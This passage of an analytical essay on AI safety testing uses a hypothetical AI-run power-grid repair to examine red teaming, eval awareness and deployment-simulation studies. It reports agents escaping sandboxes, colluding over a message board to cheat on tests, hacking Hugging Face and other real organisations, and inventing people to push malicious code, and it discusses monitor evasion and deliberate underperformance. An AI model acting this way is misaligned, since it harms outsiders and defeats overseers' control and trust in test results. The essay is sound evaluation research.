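The exercise still produced some useful evidence despite the scripting. Kernan described a commander who planned a landing while aboard an aircraft, in touch with more than 400 planners and other commanders, and who lost contact for only about 15 minutes when he moved to a ship. That was good evidence about the communications equipment, because it did not depend on what Red was free to do. Kernan recommended adopting only two of the four main ideas and said the others needed more work. Van Riper accepted that the exercise might have helped to develop procedures, but thought it could not show that the ideas worked against a thinking enemy.

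Refloating the ships was reasonable in itself, because thousands of people were waiting to take part and stopping after the first attack would have wasted most of the exercise. A red team on the grid protocol should also continue after an early success. But the testers should record that success as a failure of the original protocol, and treat any repaired version as a new protocol that needs its own test results.

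Testers should also record the attacks they refuse to allow. In the first section's test, 6 attacks out of 200 got through. If the testers had also rejected 20 others because they would crash the simulator, and half of those would have worked, the failure rate would rise from 3% to about 7% (16 out of 220). The rate in the real repair may be higher still. If one rejected attack works every time, an agent that finds it can use only that one, and $q$ is close to 1.

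Van Riper's report is a useful model for this kind of record. For most of the restrictions he listed, he gave the controllers' reason and rated the effect on the results as minor, moderate or significant. An AI red team could do the same for every safeguard it was told not to touch. Majumdar and colleagues argue that current AI red teams mostly look for flaws in the model and neglect the larger system of software, people and organisations around it. On the grid, such a team might spend weeks trying to fool the AI monitors and never ask what happens if someone phones the control room with a false order.

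### Tests that are sound within their scope

The builders of the Abbottabad mock-up did not know that they had left anything out, whereas the controllers of Millennium Challenge knew which attacks they had forbidden. Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher, discusses unknowing omissions like the builders' in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Gaikwad accepts the finding of several studies that automated red teams discover more flaws than human ones on standard safety tests, at lower cost, but points out that the tests' designers choose in advance which harms count. An automated attacker searches that list thoroughly, but nothing directs it to look for harms outside the list.

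Gaikwad draws a comparison with cryptography, where academics judged a system's security by its mathematics for about two decades. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that thieves had almost always exploited badly built equipment, setup mistakes and careless bank procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Later researchers found that they could recover a secret key by measuring how long a device took to calculate, or by making its hardware malfunction. The mathematical proofs were correct, but they did not cover attacks like these.

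American regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so sixteen years of data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. In 2020 a study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Other researchers had documented the problem fifteen years earlier, but nobody had fixed it.

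Gaikwad also ran a small experiment in which he gave an open AI model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. By the rule of three, the English result puts a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, but that bound holds only for English requests. The failure rate in the other languages was more than twice as high.

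The experiment has limits. Another AI model judged which answers were unsafe, and no native speakers checked the results. Gaikwad's significance test assumes the 375 requests are independent, but they are the same 75 requests repeated in five languages. The contrast still holds after a rough correction. If each language contributed the average of 7 unsafe answers and the analyst compared only one language with English, the chance of a gap that large would be under 1%.

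Gaikwad agrees that it helps when developers fix missed harms reported after release, but argues that some harms will keep escaping notice because the incident records come mostly from English-language news. For a decisive task, a fix after release would come too late, because developers would first learn of a missed attack from the blackout itself.

He recommends bringing in evaluators whose experience differs from the designers', and measuring separately how well a test searches its list and how fast new entries are added. He also thinks anyone who publishes a test should state what it excludes. He supports the case for outsiders with a few well-chosen examples, which cannot show how often outsiders find what insiders miss. He says he would be proved wrong if an automated attacker working only from an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators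 did.

### Can a red team stand in for a more capable model?

Outsiders can add knowledge the red team lacks, but the agents on the grid might still be better attackers than anyone testing the protocol. A common reply is that testers can compensate by giving the red team more time, information and access than the agents will have.

Millennium Challenge offers some support for the idea that a weaker side with good information can find a serious flaw. Red had 90 people against Blue's 350, and its technology was worse. But Van Riper had studied how American forces fight, and Kernan complained that he "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". The exercise doesn't settle what to conclude in a safety case when a weaker side finds no serious flaw.

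A simple model separates what extra time can do from what it cannot. Suppose the protocol may contain one flaw that the agents could exploit. Let $c$ be the chance that the flaw is of a kind the red team could discover eventually, $\lambda$ the rate at which it would discover such a flaw, and $t$ the time it has. Then

$$P(\text{red team finds nothing} \mid \text{flaw exists}) = (1-c) + c\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

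A slow team can make up for its slowness by taking more time, which shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. Suppose $c$ is 80% and the operator initially puts the chance of a flaw at 50%. If the team finds nothing in the time it would need, on average, to find a flaw within its reach, that chance falls to 33%. If it still has found nothing after three times as long, the chance falls to 19%, and it never falls below 17% however long the team continues.

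Information and access can raise $c$ as well as $\lambda$. An agent might have to work out how the monitors behave from a few clues, whereas a red team with the monitors' code can read it. This access helps when the agents' advantage is in guessing facts about the safeguards, but much less when the attack depends on an idea about industrial software that nobody on the team has had. Adding a different kind of expert may then help more than adding another month, just as a pilot's question about the walls might have helped more than many more practice flights.

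An operator could roughly estimate $c$ by comparing an older red team with a newer model. If the model finds 20 attacks that work, and the team had found 16 of them when it had plenty of time, $c$ is about 80% for that pair. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out attacks that both missed, and it is weak evidence about a model more capable than either.

The red team may not have more time than the AI agents to look for weaknesses, either. Ten people working 40 hours a week for six weeks put in 2,400 hours. A thousand agents working around the clock for ten days put in 240,000, so they would match the red team by spending 1% of their time on the search. The operator could run an automated red team at the same scale, which would search much faster than people but might still lack the idea needed to find a particular weakness.

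Using the same model for the attack and the repair would remove the difference in ability, unless the model deliberately attacked badly. The operator could have human experts direct the model and check its attempts, which would make deliberate failure harder to hide where the experts can recognise a good attack. They are least able to recognise good attacks that they could not have thought of themselves.

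## Two OpenAI studies that compare safety tests with real use

The planners of a raid learn what their rehearsal left out only once, during the raid. Chatbot developers get far more evidence, because they can estimate how often a new model will misbehave, release it, and count how often it does in a large sample of real conversations. OpenAI published two studies in 2026 that measured the gap between test and deployment this way, one for chat and one for coding work.

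Both studies examined what a model does when nobody has directed it to cause harm. Neither tested safeguards against a deliberate attack, so neither provides a value for $q$, the chance that the safeguards fail once an AI attacks. But they measured behavior in both safety tests and real use, which the grid operator cannot do.

### Carrying a failure rate to a new setting

Suppose the grid's red team found that attacks got past the safeguards 0.2% of the time during routine repairs and 4% of the time during emergency repairs, when the reviewers were in a hurry. If 90% of the test attacks came during routine repairs, the overall failure rate in the test was 0.58%. If attacks on the real grid are split evenly between routine and emergency repairs, the failure rate there will be 2.1% with the same safeguards.

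The general rule is to take the failure rate for each type of situation and weight it by how common that type will be in the new setting:

$$q_{\text{real}} = \sum_s P_{\text{real}}(s)\, q_s,$$

where $P_{\text{real}}(s)$ is the share of real attacks that come in situations of type $s$, and $q_s$ is the failure rate the testers measured for that type. For the even split, this is $0.5 \times 0.2\% + 0.5 \times 4\% = 2.1\%$.

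This works only if the safeguards fail as often in a real emergency repair as in a simulated one. The operator must also know how common each type will be and have tested every type that will occur.

Reweighting can also show how little testing some situations received. In a test of 300 attacks with the 90/10 mix, only 30 would come during emergency repairs. Even if none of them got through, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate during emergency repairs would be about 10%, by the zero-failure rule from the section on flight software. If real use were split evenly, emergency repairs alone could add up to 5 percentage points to the real failure rate.

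### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) proposes testing a new model on the mix of situations found in real use. The researchers take a user's conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks that reply for misconduct. Repeating this over a random sample of conversations gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After the release, the same graders check real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rate of misconduct with the forecast.

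The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, all with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4 after its release, so 1.3 million is not the number of replies that a new model rewrote. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

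The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to the user, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real results already existed. For GPT-5.4 they were stricter, registering forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. The team later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Both had made deployment simulation look better than it was, and the published results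 correct them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Before releasing a model, a developer will want to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI's standard test for this, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories, so the three changes of model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the rate of misbehavior in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the standard test did so in 7 (54%), close to chance. Over all 27 comparisons, the difference was smaller, with 20 correct predictions against 16.

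Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods disagreed in five of them, and the simulation was right each time, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the methods were equally good. The five cases are also not independent, because three concern extremist content. On that subject, the standard test found no unsafe answers from any of the four models, so it couldn't predict a change in either direction. In real use, GPT-5 produced extremist content in 0.1 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 4.6. The standard test was too small, or its prompts were too unlike real ones, to detect a problem that rare.

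Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how reliable the method is in its current form.

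The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast either, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change a lot.

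To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the mix of conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings. Those surroundings caused most of the largest errors. With perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The weights $P_{\text{real}}(s)$ were roughly right, but some of the rates $q_s$ were badly wrong, even though the test used real conversations. The team suspects the main cause was a difference in the software that produced the replies, and says it has since fixed that difference.

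The weights still matter, since the researchers' average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when they started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Rates in real use often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time.

The forecast rate and the rate measured in real use can match closely and both be wrong, because the same graders produced both figures. If a model deceived people in a way the graders could not recognise, both would be too low. The graders for dishonesty read the model's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

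### Simulating an agent's surroundings

Chat is easy to test with this method because a reply usually depends on little besides the conversation. An agent that repairs software might use its tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and networks that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would give realistic results, but it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

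Williams and colleagues tried having a second AI model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. To measure realism, they showed another model one real continuation and one simulated one, and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

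This result is promising for the grid, but it shows only that one model could not tell the difference. The original record also becomes less useful when the new agent takes different steps from the old one. If an agent were doing a repair that nobody had attempted before, the simulator would have few past results to copy.

### How often models recognise a test

One reason to use real conversations is to avoid evaluation awareness. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 a complete record of GPT-5.2 at work and asked whether the record came from a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

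| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
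| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding problems) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The fresh copy could identify almost every record from a conventional test, usually from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. The maths competition was almost always recognisable, yet the model rarely reasoned about how anyone would grade it. Among the tests for scheming, about 6,000 of the 10,000 records came from one set, which gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety test. The metagaming rate was 96% in that set and ranged from 0% to 78% in the others.

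A model's reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influences it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), found that most of them almost never mentioned being in a test, and warns that monitors will miss any model that acts on awareness it does not express. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that reviewers of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published this figure without estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

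### Six models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a November study for OpenAI, compared six models' behavior in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behavior at similar moments in real coding work. All six did worse in the test. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows somebody is testing it.

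According to Infobae, a news site that reported the study's figures, the models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases from anonymised Codex records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Statements that they were in a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The model's guess about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. When it correctly concluded that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 46.1% overall. When it instead thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, it succeeded in only 22.8%. A model that makes this mistake has a good reason to ignore a genuine warning, because it takes the warning for a planted instruction.

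These figures alone do not show that wrong guesses caused the failures, because some warnings may have been badly worded, which could have made them harder both to identify and to obey. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective improved performance substantially, and naming an incorrect one reduced it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour.

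This result is weaker evidence that awareness by itself is harmless. In most of the test cases, the models already said they were in a test, so telling them may have given them little new information. A better check would be to make them believe the test was real work, which is much harder.

Wrong guesses could account for gaps of the size the study found. If a model went from always guessing wrong to guessing right, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 61.3%, the gain would be 38.5 points, slightly more than the largest gap. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often named the wrong objective. But there were only six models, and the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

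Rough matching can create a gap even if the models behave the same way in both settings. Suppose a model respects 90% of clear warnings and 40% of ambiguous ones. If half the warnings in the test are clear, it succeeds 65% of the time. If 90% of the warnings in real work are clear, it succeeds 85% of the time. This 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of warnings, and researchers could remove it by reweighting if they could sort the warnings by difficulty. If a gap remained within each type of warning, $q_s$ itself would have changed, and no choice of weights would correct it.

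### Why the gap can go either way

Earlier evidence suggested, as people had expected, that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models not to take covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the rate of covert actions in one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that growing awareness of tests might have affected the result. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers found that removing signs of test awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert actions, and adding such signs reduced them.

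*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that found a similar effect in one of Anthropic's models. In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

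These results conflict less with the OpenAI study than they seem to, because the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test was for. A model trying to do well can succeed by being honest if it correctly guesses that the test is about honesty, but it may do badly if it guesses wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation. In that study, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its boundaries.

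This makes it less attractive to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, which is a common remedy. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, also lists making tests more like deployment and limiting what models learn about tests in training. Suppressing awareness might raise or lower a model's score, depending on what the model had believed, and the tester would still have to show that the new score was closer to real behaviour.

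Making a test more realistic does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a security test that a model takes for real work. If the developer then uses the model for a different kind of security job, the model may behave differently because the job is different.

Conversely, an agent could mistake a real decisive task for a test. The work on unverbalised awareness found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. An instruction to save a country's power grid within ten days is not very plausible, even when the emergency is real. The models in the coding study sometimes said they were being tested while doing ordinary work, so the grid operator should not assume that the agents will believe in the emergency. An agent that did not believe in it might treat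 a real warning as part of an exercise.

### OpenAI's reading of the results

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concluded from the coding study that the test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better in it also tended to do better in real work. But a model's awareness of being tested could lead developers to overestimate or underestimate how often it would misbehave after release. The company also noted that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

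A test that ranks two models correctly is enough for an operator choosing between them, even if both scores are too low, but an operator whose safety case must show that a risk is below 1% also needs the scores to be accurate. Suppose a seventh model respected warnings in 50% of test cases. If the gap between its test and real-work rates fell within the range of the other six, its rate in real work would be between about 60% and 87%. That range of gaps may not apply to newer models if they are better at recognising tests.

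The tests erred in both directions, so it is not safe to rely on them as pessimistic estimates. The coding test exaggerated how often models ignored warnings, but deployment simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The direction of the error depended on the behaviour and on how the researchers had built the test.

OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation of models in use and with adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for misconduct. The audits can find problems that the fixed tests leave out. However, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the audit results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real work.

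### Situations that no test included

Deployment simulation can find only the failures that occur in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including one. They suggest testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this, which is the reweighting formula in reverse. The grid's testers could run half their attacks during emergency repairs to measure the 4% more precisely, then give emergency repairs their true weight in the final estimate.

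This works only for situations that the testers can produce. A unique task will probably include some that they never thought of, and for those there is no $q_s$ to put into the formula. Suppose a share $u$ of real attacks comes in such situations. Then

$$q_{\text{real}} = (1-u)\,q_{\text{tested}} + u\,q_{\text{new}},$$

where $q_{\text{tested}}$ is the reweighted rate for the situations in the test and $q_{\text{new}}$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If $q_{\text{tested}}$ is 0.58% and $u$ is 5%, the real failure rate could be anywhere between 0.55% and 5.55%. The operator has to guess $u$ as well.

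New abilities can create new situations even when the work looks familiar. OpenAI described an internal model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had been used to disprove a mathematical conjecture. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Because staff were monitoring it, they could suspend access, build new tests from the misbehavior they had seen, strengthen the safeguards and restore access. An operator could follow the same procedure in the early, low-risk part of the grid repair, but not after a blackout.

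The grid operator also lacks the material that deployment simulation starts from, because nobody has used AI agents for such a repair. Records of past maintenance could replace some of it. Testers could stop each record at a decision an engineer had to make and let the agent choose the next step. The sample would represent ordinary maintenance well, but would contain few emergencies and no repair of the whole network.

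### From ordinary conduct to deliberate attack

In both OpenAI studies, the situations came from what users happened to ask or from work that employees and customers needed done. A hostile agent could instead wait for an emergency repair. The failure rate would then be 4%, about seven times the 0.58% average, however rare such repairs were. If an attacker can choose the situation freely, the operator should use the worst $q_s$ across all situations, including those the tests never covered.

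The coding study's main result also has no direct equivalent in a control evaluation, where the red team tells the model to attack, unless the model deliberately underperforms. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possible. A model might do so because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or to get developers to release it or monitor it less.

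Evaluation awareness could affect the safeguards too, because the monitors are also AI models. A monitor that recognised a simulated grid might treat an attack as more likely and flag more actions than it would on an ordinary night on the real grid. The OpenAI studies did not measure this, but their figures give some idea of how large the effect could be. In the first section's example, the monitors missed 10% of attacks and the engineers missed 30% of those, so $q$ was 3%. If the monitors' miss rate were 10 percentage points higher on the real grid, $q$ would be 6%, and if it were 37 points higher, $q$ would be about 14%.

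The operator could look for this gap by running the same fake attacks in the simulator and in the live review queue. The comparison would be fair only if the monitors could not tell the fake attacks from real ones. The operator could partly check this as the OpenAI team did, by giving a fresh copy of the monitor a mix of real and planted changes and asking which came from a test.

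## The cyber evaluations of 2026 that reached real systems

Several cyber evaluations in 2026 reached real systems, so they did not fit the separation between tests and real use that the comparisons in both OpenAI studies assume. In a cyber evaluation, testers have an AI agent try to break into practice computers so they can judge how dangerous its hacking skills are. They usually switch off the filters that would block such work in a public product, because they want to see everything the model can do. They rely on the test environment to protect everyone else.

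No red team told these models to attack outsiders, so the tests don't give a value for $q$. But the grid operator depends on sandboxes twice, first to test the protocol and then, during the repair, to try out each patch. The incidents show how a test environment can differ from what its owners think they have built.

### An escape that began in May

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem to the spring. The agents were allowed to fetch software packages from an internal service, and OpenAI had wrongly assumed that they could not use it to reach the internet or to contact agents working on other tasks.

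Agents began leaving one another messages on the service on 12 May, and by 26 May they had used it to get online. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, but agents got back on the internet the next day through a different flaw.

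OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm about activity on its own systems. By then the environment had been open for nearly eight weeks, apart from a break of two or three days around the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

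Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). But the work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training, so the account of who missed which warning comes mainly from OpenAI.

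### Connections that nobody knew were open

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. Claude's instructions described the test environments, supplied by an outside firm, Irregular, as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

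Claude got out through an open connection and did not have to defeat any barrier, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Someone at Irregular or Anthropic could probably have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the environment, but no check that simple would have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

Once online, Claude attacked the systems of three real organisations. One organisation had a web address that matched the name of the fictional company in the exercise. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

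Anthropic's first review missed a set of runs, which the company came across in August while collecting records for METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, so at least one environment had been open for about six months before anyone noticed the problem. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious.

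Anthropic also corrected its July explanation that Claude had mistaken the real companies for part of a simulation. It now thinks its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied on Claude's own written reasoning. Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run and made that evidence clearer, the model continued in much the same way until the evidence was unambiguous.

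Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't show how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance. Anthropic chose runs in which Claude might have got online, and many of those environments may have been properly sealed. The relevant rate would count only the runs with an open connection.

Other developers had the same problem in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents involving its models. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) identifies one partner as Irregular and describes another fictional target whose name matched a real web address. According to The Record, Meta also reported a case, and Irregular did not say how many there were in total.

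Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, which Irregular had fixed before 30 July. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. If only one scenario was faulty, anyone who has relied on Irregular's results can discard those from that scenario, but they have to check all the results if the fault lay in how Irregular or its customers set up environments in general.

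### A connection left open on purpose

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all. It deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI made a false assumption about what the agents would do with that access, but its *Incident Report* makes clear that no agent escaped from its sandbox.

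In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

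This went on from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the test. They stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, which came from general network monitoring because AISI had none designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

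Testers also assumed, often wrongly, that agents could complete their tasks by permitted means. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not succeed without going beyond the task. This only partly explains the agents' behavior, because some broke the limits even when they had what they needed to stay within them.

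The grid repair could easily produce the same situation. Each agent can change the software in only one substation at a time, but some faults may need a matching change in a neighboring substation. An agent told to fix such a fault has an impossible task. The operator's tests should therefore include repairs that the agents can't finish with their permissions, to see whether they stop and report the problem.

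### What the test actually measured

If a test environment differs from its description, the result comes from a different test than the one reported. OpenAI's evaluation was supposed to measure whether a model could find and use a software weakness by itself. According to Greenblatt, within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on the whole test. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of what one model can do alone.

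Hidden contact between agents can also reduce the evidence that a large number of runs provides. Suppose the grid's testers record 1,200 failed attacks by agents in separate sandboxes. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the protocol's failure rate would be 0.25%. But if the agents were exchanging notes and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 121. The 1,200 attacks would then provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 26%.

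An unnoticed internet connection can distort the failure rate. In the first section's test, 6 attacks out of 200 succeeded. Suppose the testers later discover that 50 of the runs had internet access, which let the agents look up manuals for the substation software, and that 5 of the 6 successes came from those runs. The failure rate was then 10% with access and 0.7% without it. The reported 3% applies to neither condition, so the operator has to know which one the real agents will work in.

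The testers can repair the analysis because they know from their record of network traffic which runs were open. Without that record, they would have to discard all 200 runs and start again.

### Tests that can do the damage themselves

Uuk and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently realistic test of a dangerous property would itself be dangerous. AISI's exercise is a clear example. Real internet access brought the test closer to the conditions a human attacker would have, but it also let the agents reach strangers. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on the vigilance of people, some of whom had never agreed to take part in a test.

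A little arithmetic shows why this limits tests of a decisive task. If each test attack has a chance $h$ of doing serious real damage, the chance of at least one such accident in $n$ independent attacks is

$$P(\text{damage during testing}) = 1-(1-h)^n.$$

To show that the protocol fails less than 1% of the time, the grid operator needs about 300 attacks without a failure. Suppose the testers ran those attacks on the live grid, with nothing but the protocol to stop them. If the protocol fails 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one attack gets through and causes the blackout. If it fails only 0.1% of the time, the chance is still 26%. A fully realistic test with enough attacks to be informative could easily be more dangerous than the repair.

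So testers have to remove some realism, either by blocking the harmful step (as with the fake changes that never reach a substation) or by simulating everything the agent can touch. A simulation protects outsiders as long as the agent can't reach anything outside it, but its results are hard to compare with a live test's.

### Why live and simulated figures do not compare

Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs in AISI's live exercise. Anthropic later tested how its models behaved in simulations based on the summer's incidents, including AISI's. These were the results for three of the models:

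| Simulated behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Trying to leave the sandbox during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attacking a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's and AISI's results for Mythos 5 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the model is four times as dangerous in a simulation as on the real internet. Anthropic's hacking exercise placed the only solution outside the permitted area and used an automated tester that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. AISI's testers did neither on purpose. The measures also differed, since Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, while AISI catalogued every distinct action outside the limits of the test, whether or not it was severe.

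AISI's runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files that it had left online. Even 43 independent runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% around the 21%, and the true uncertainty is larger.

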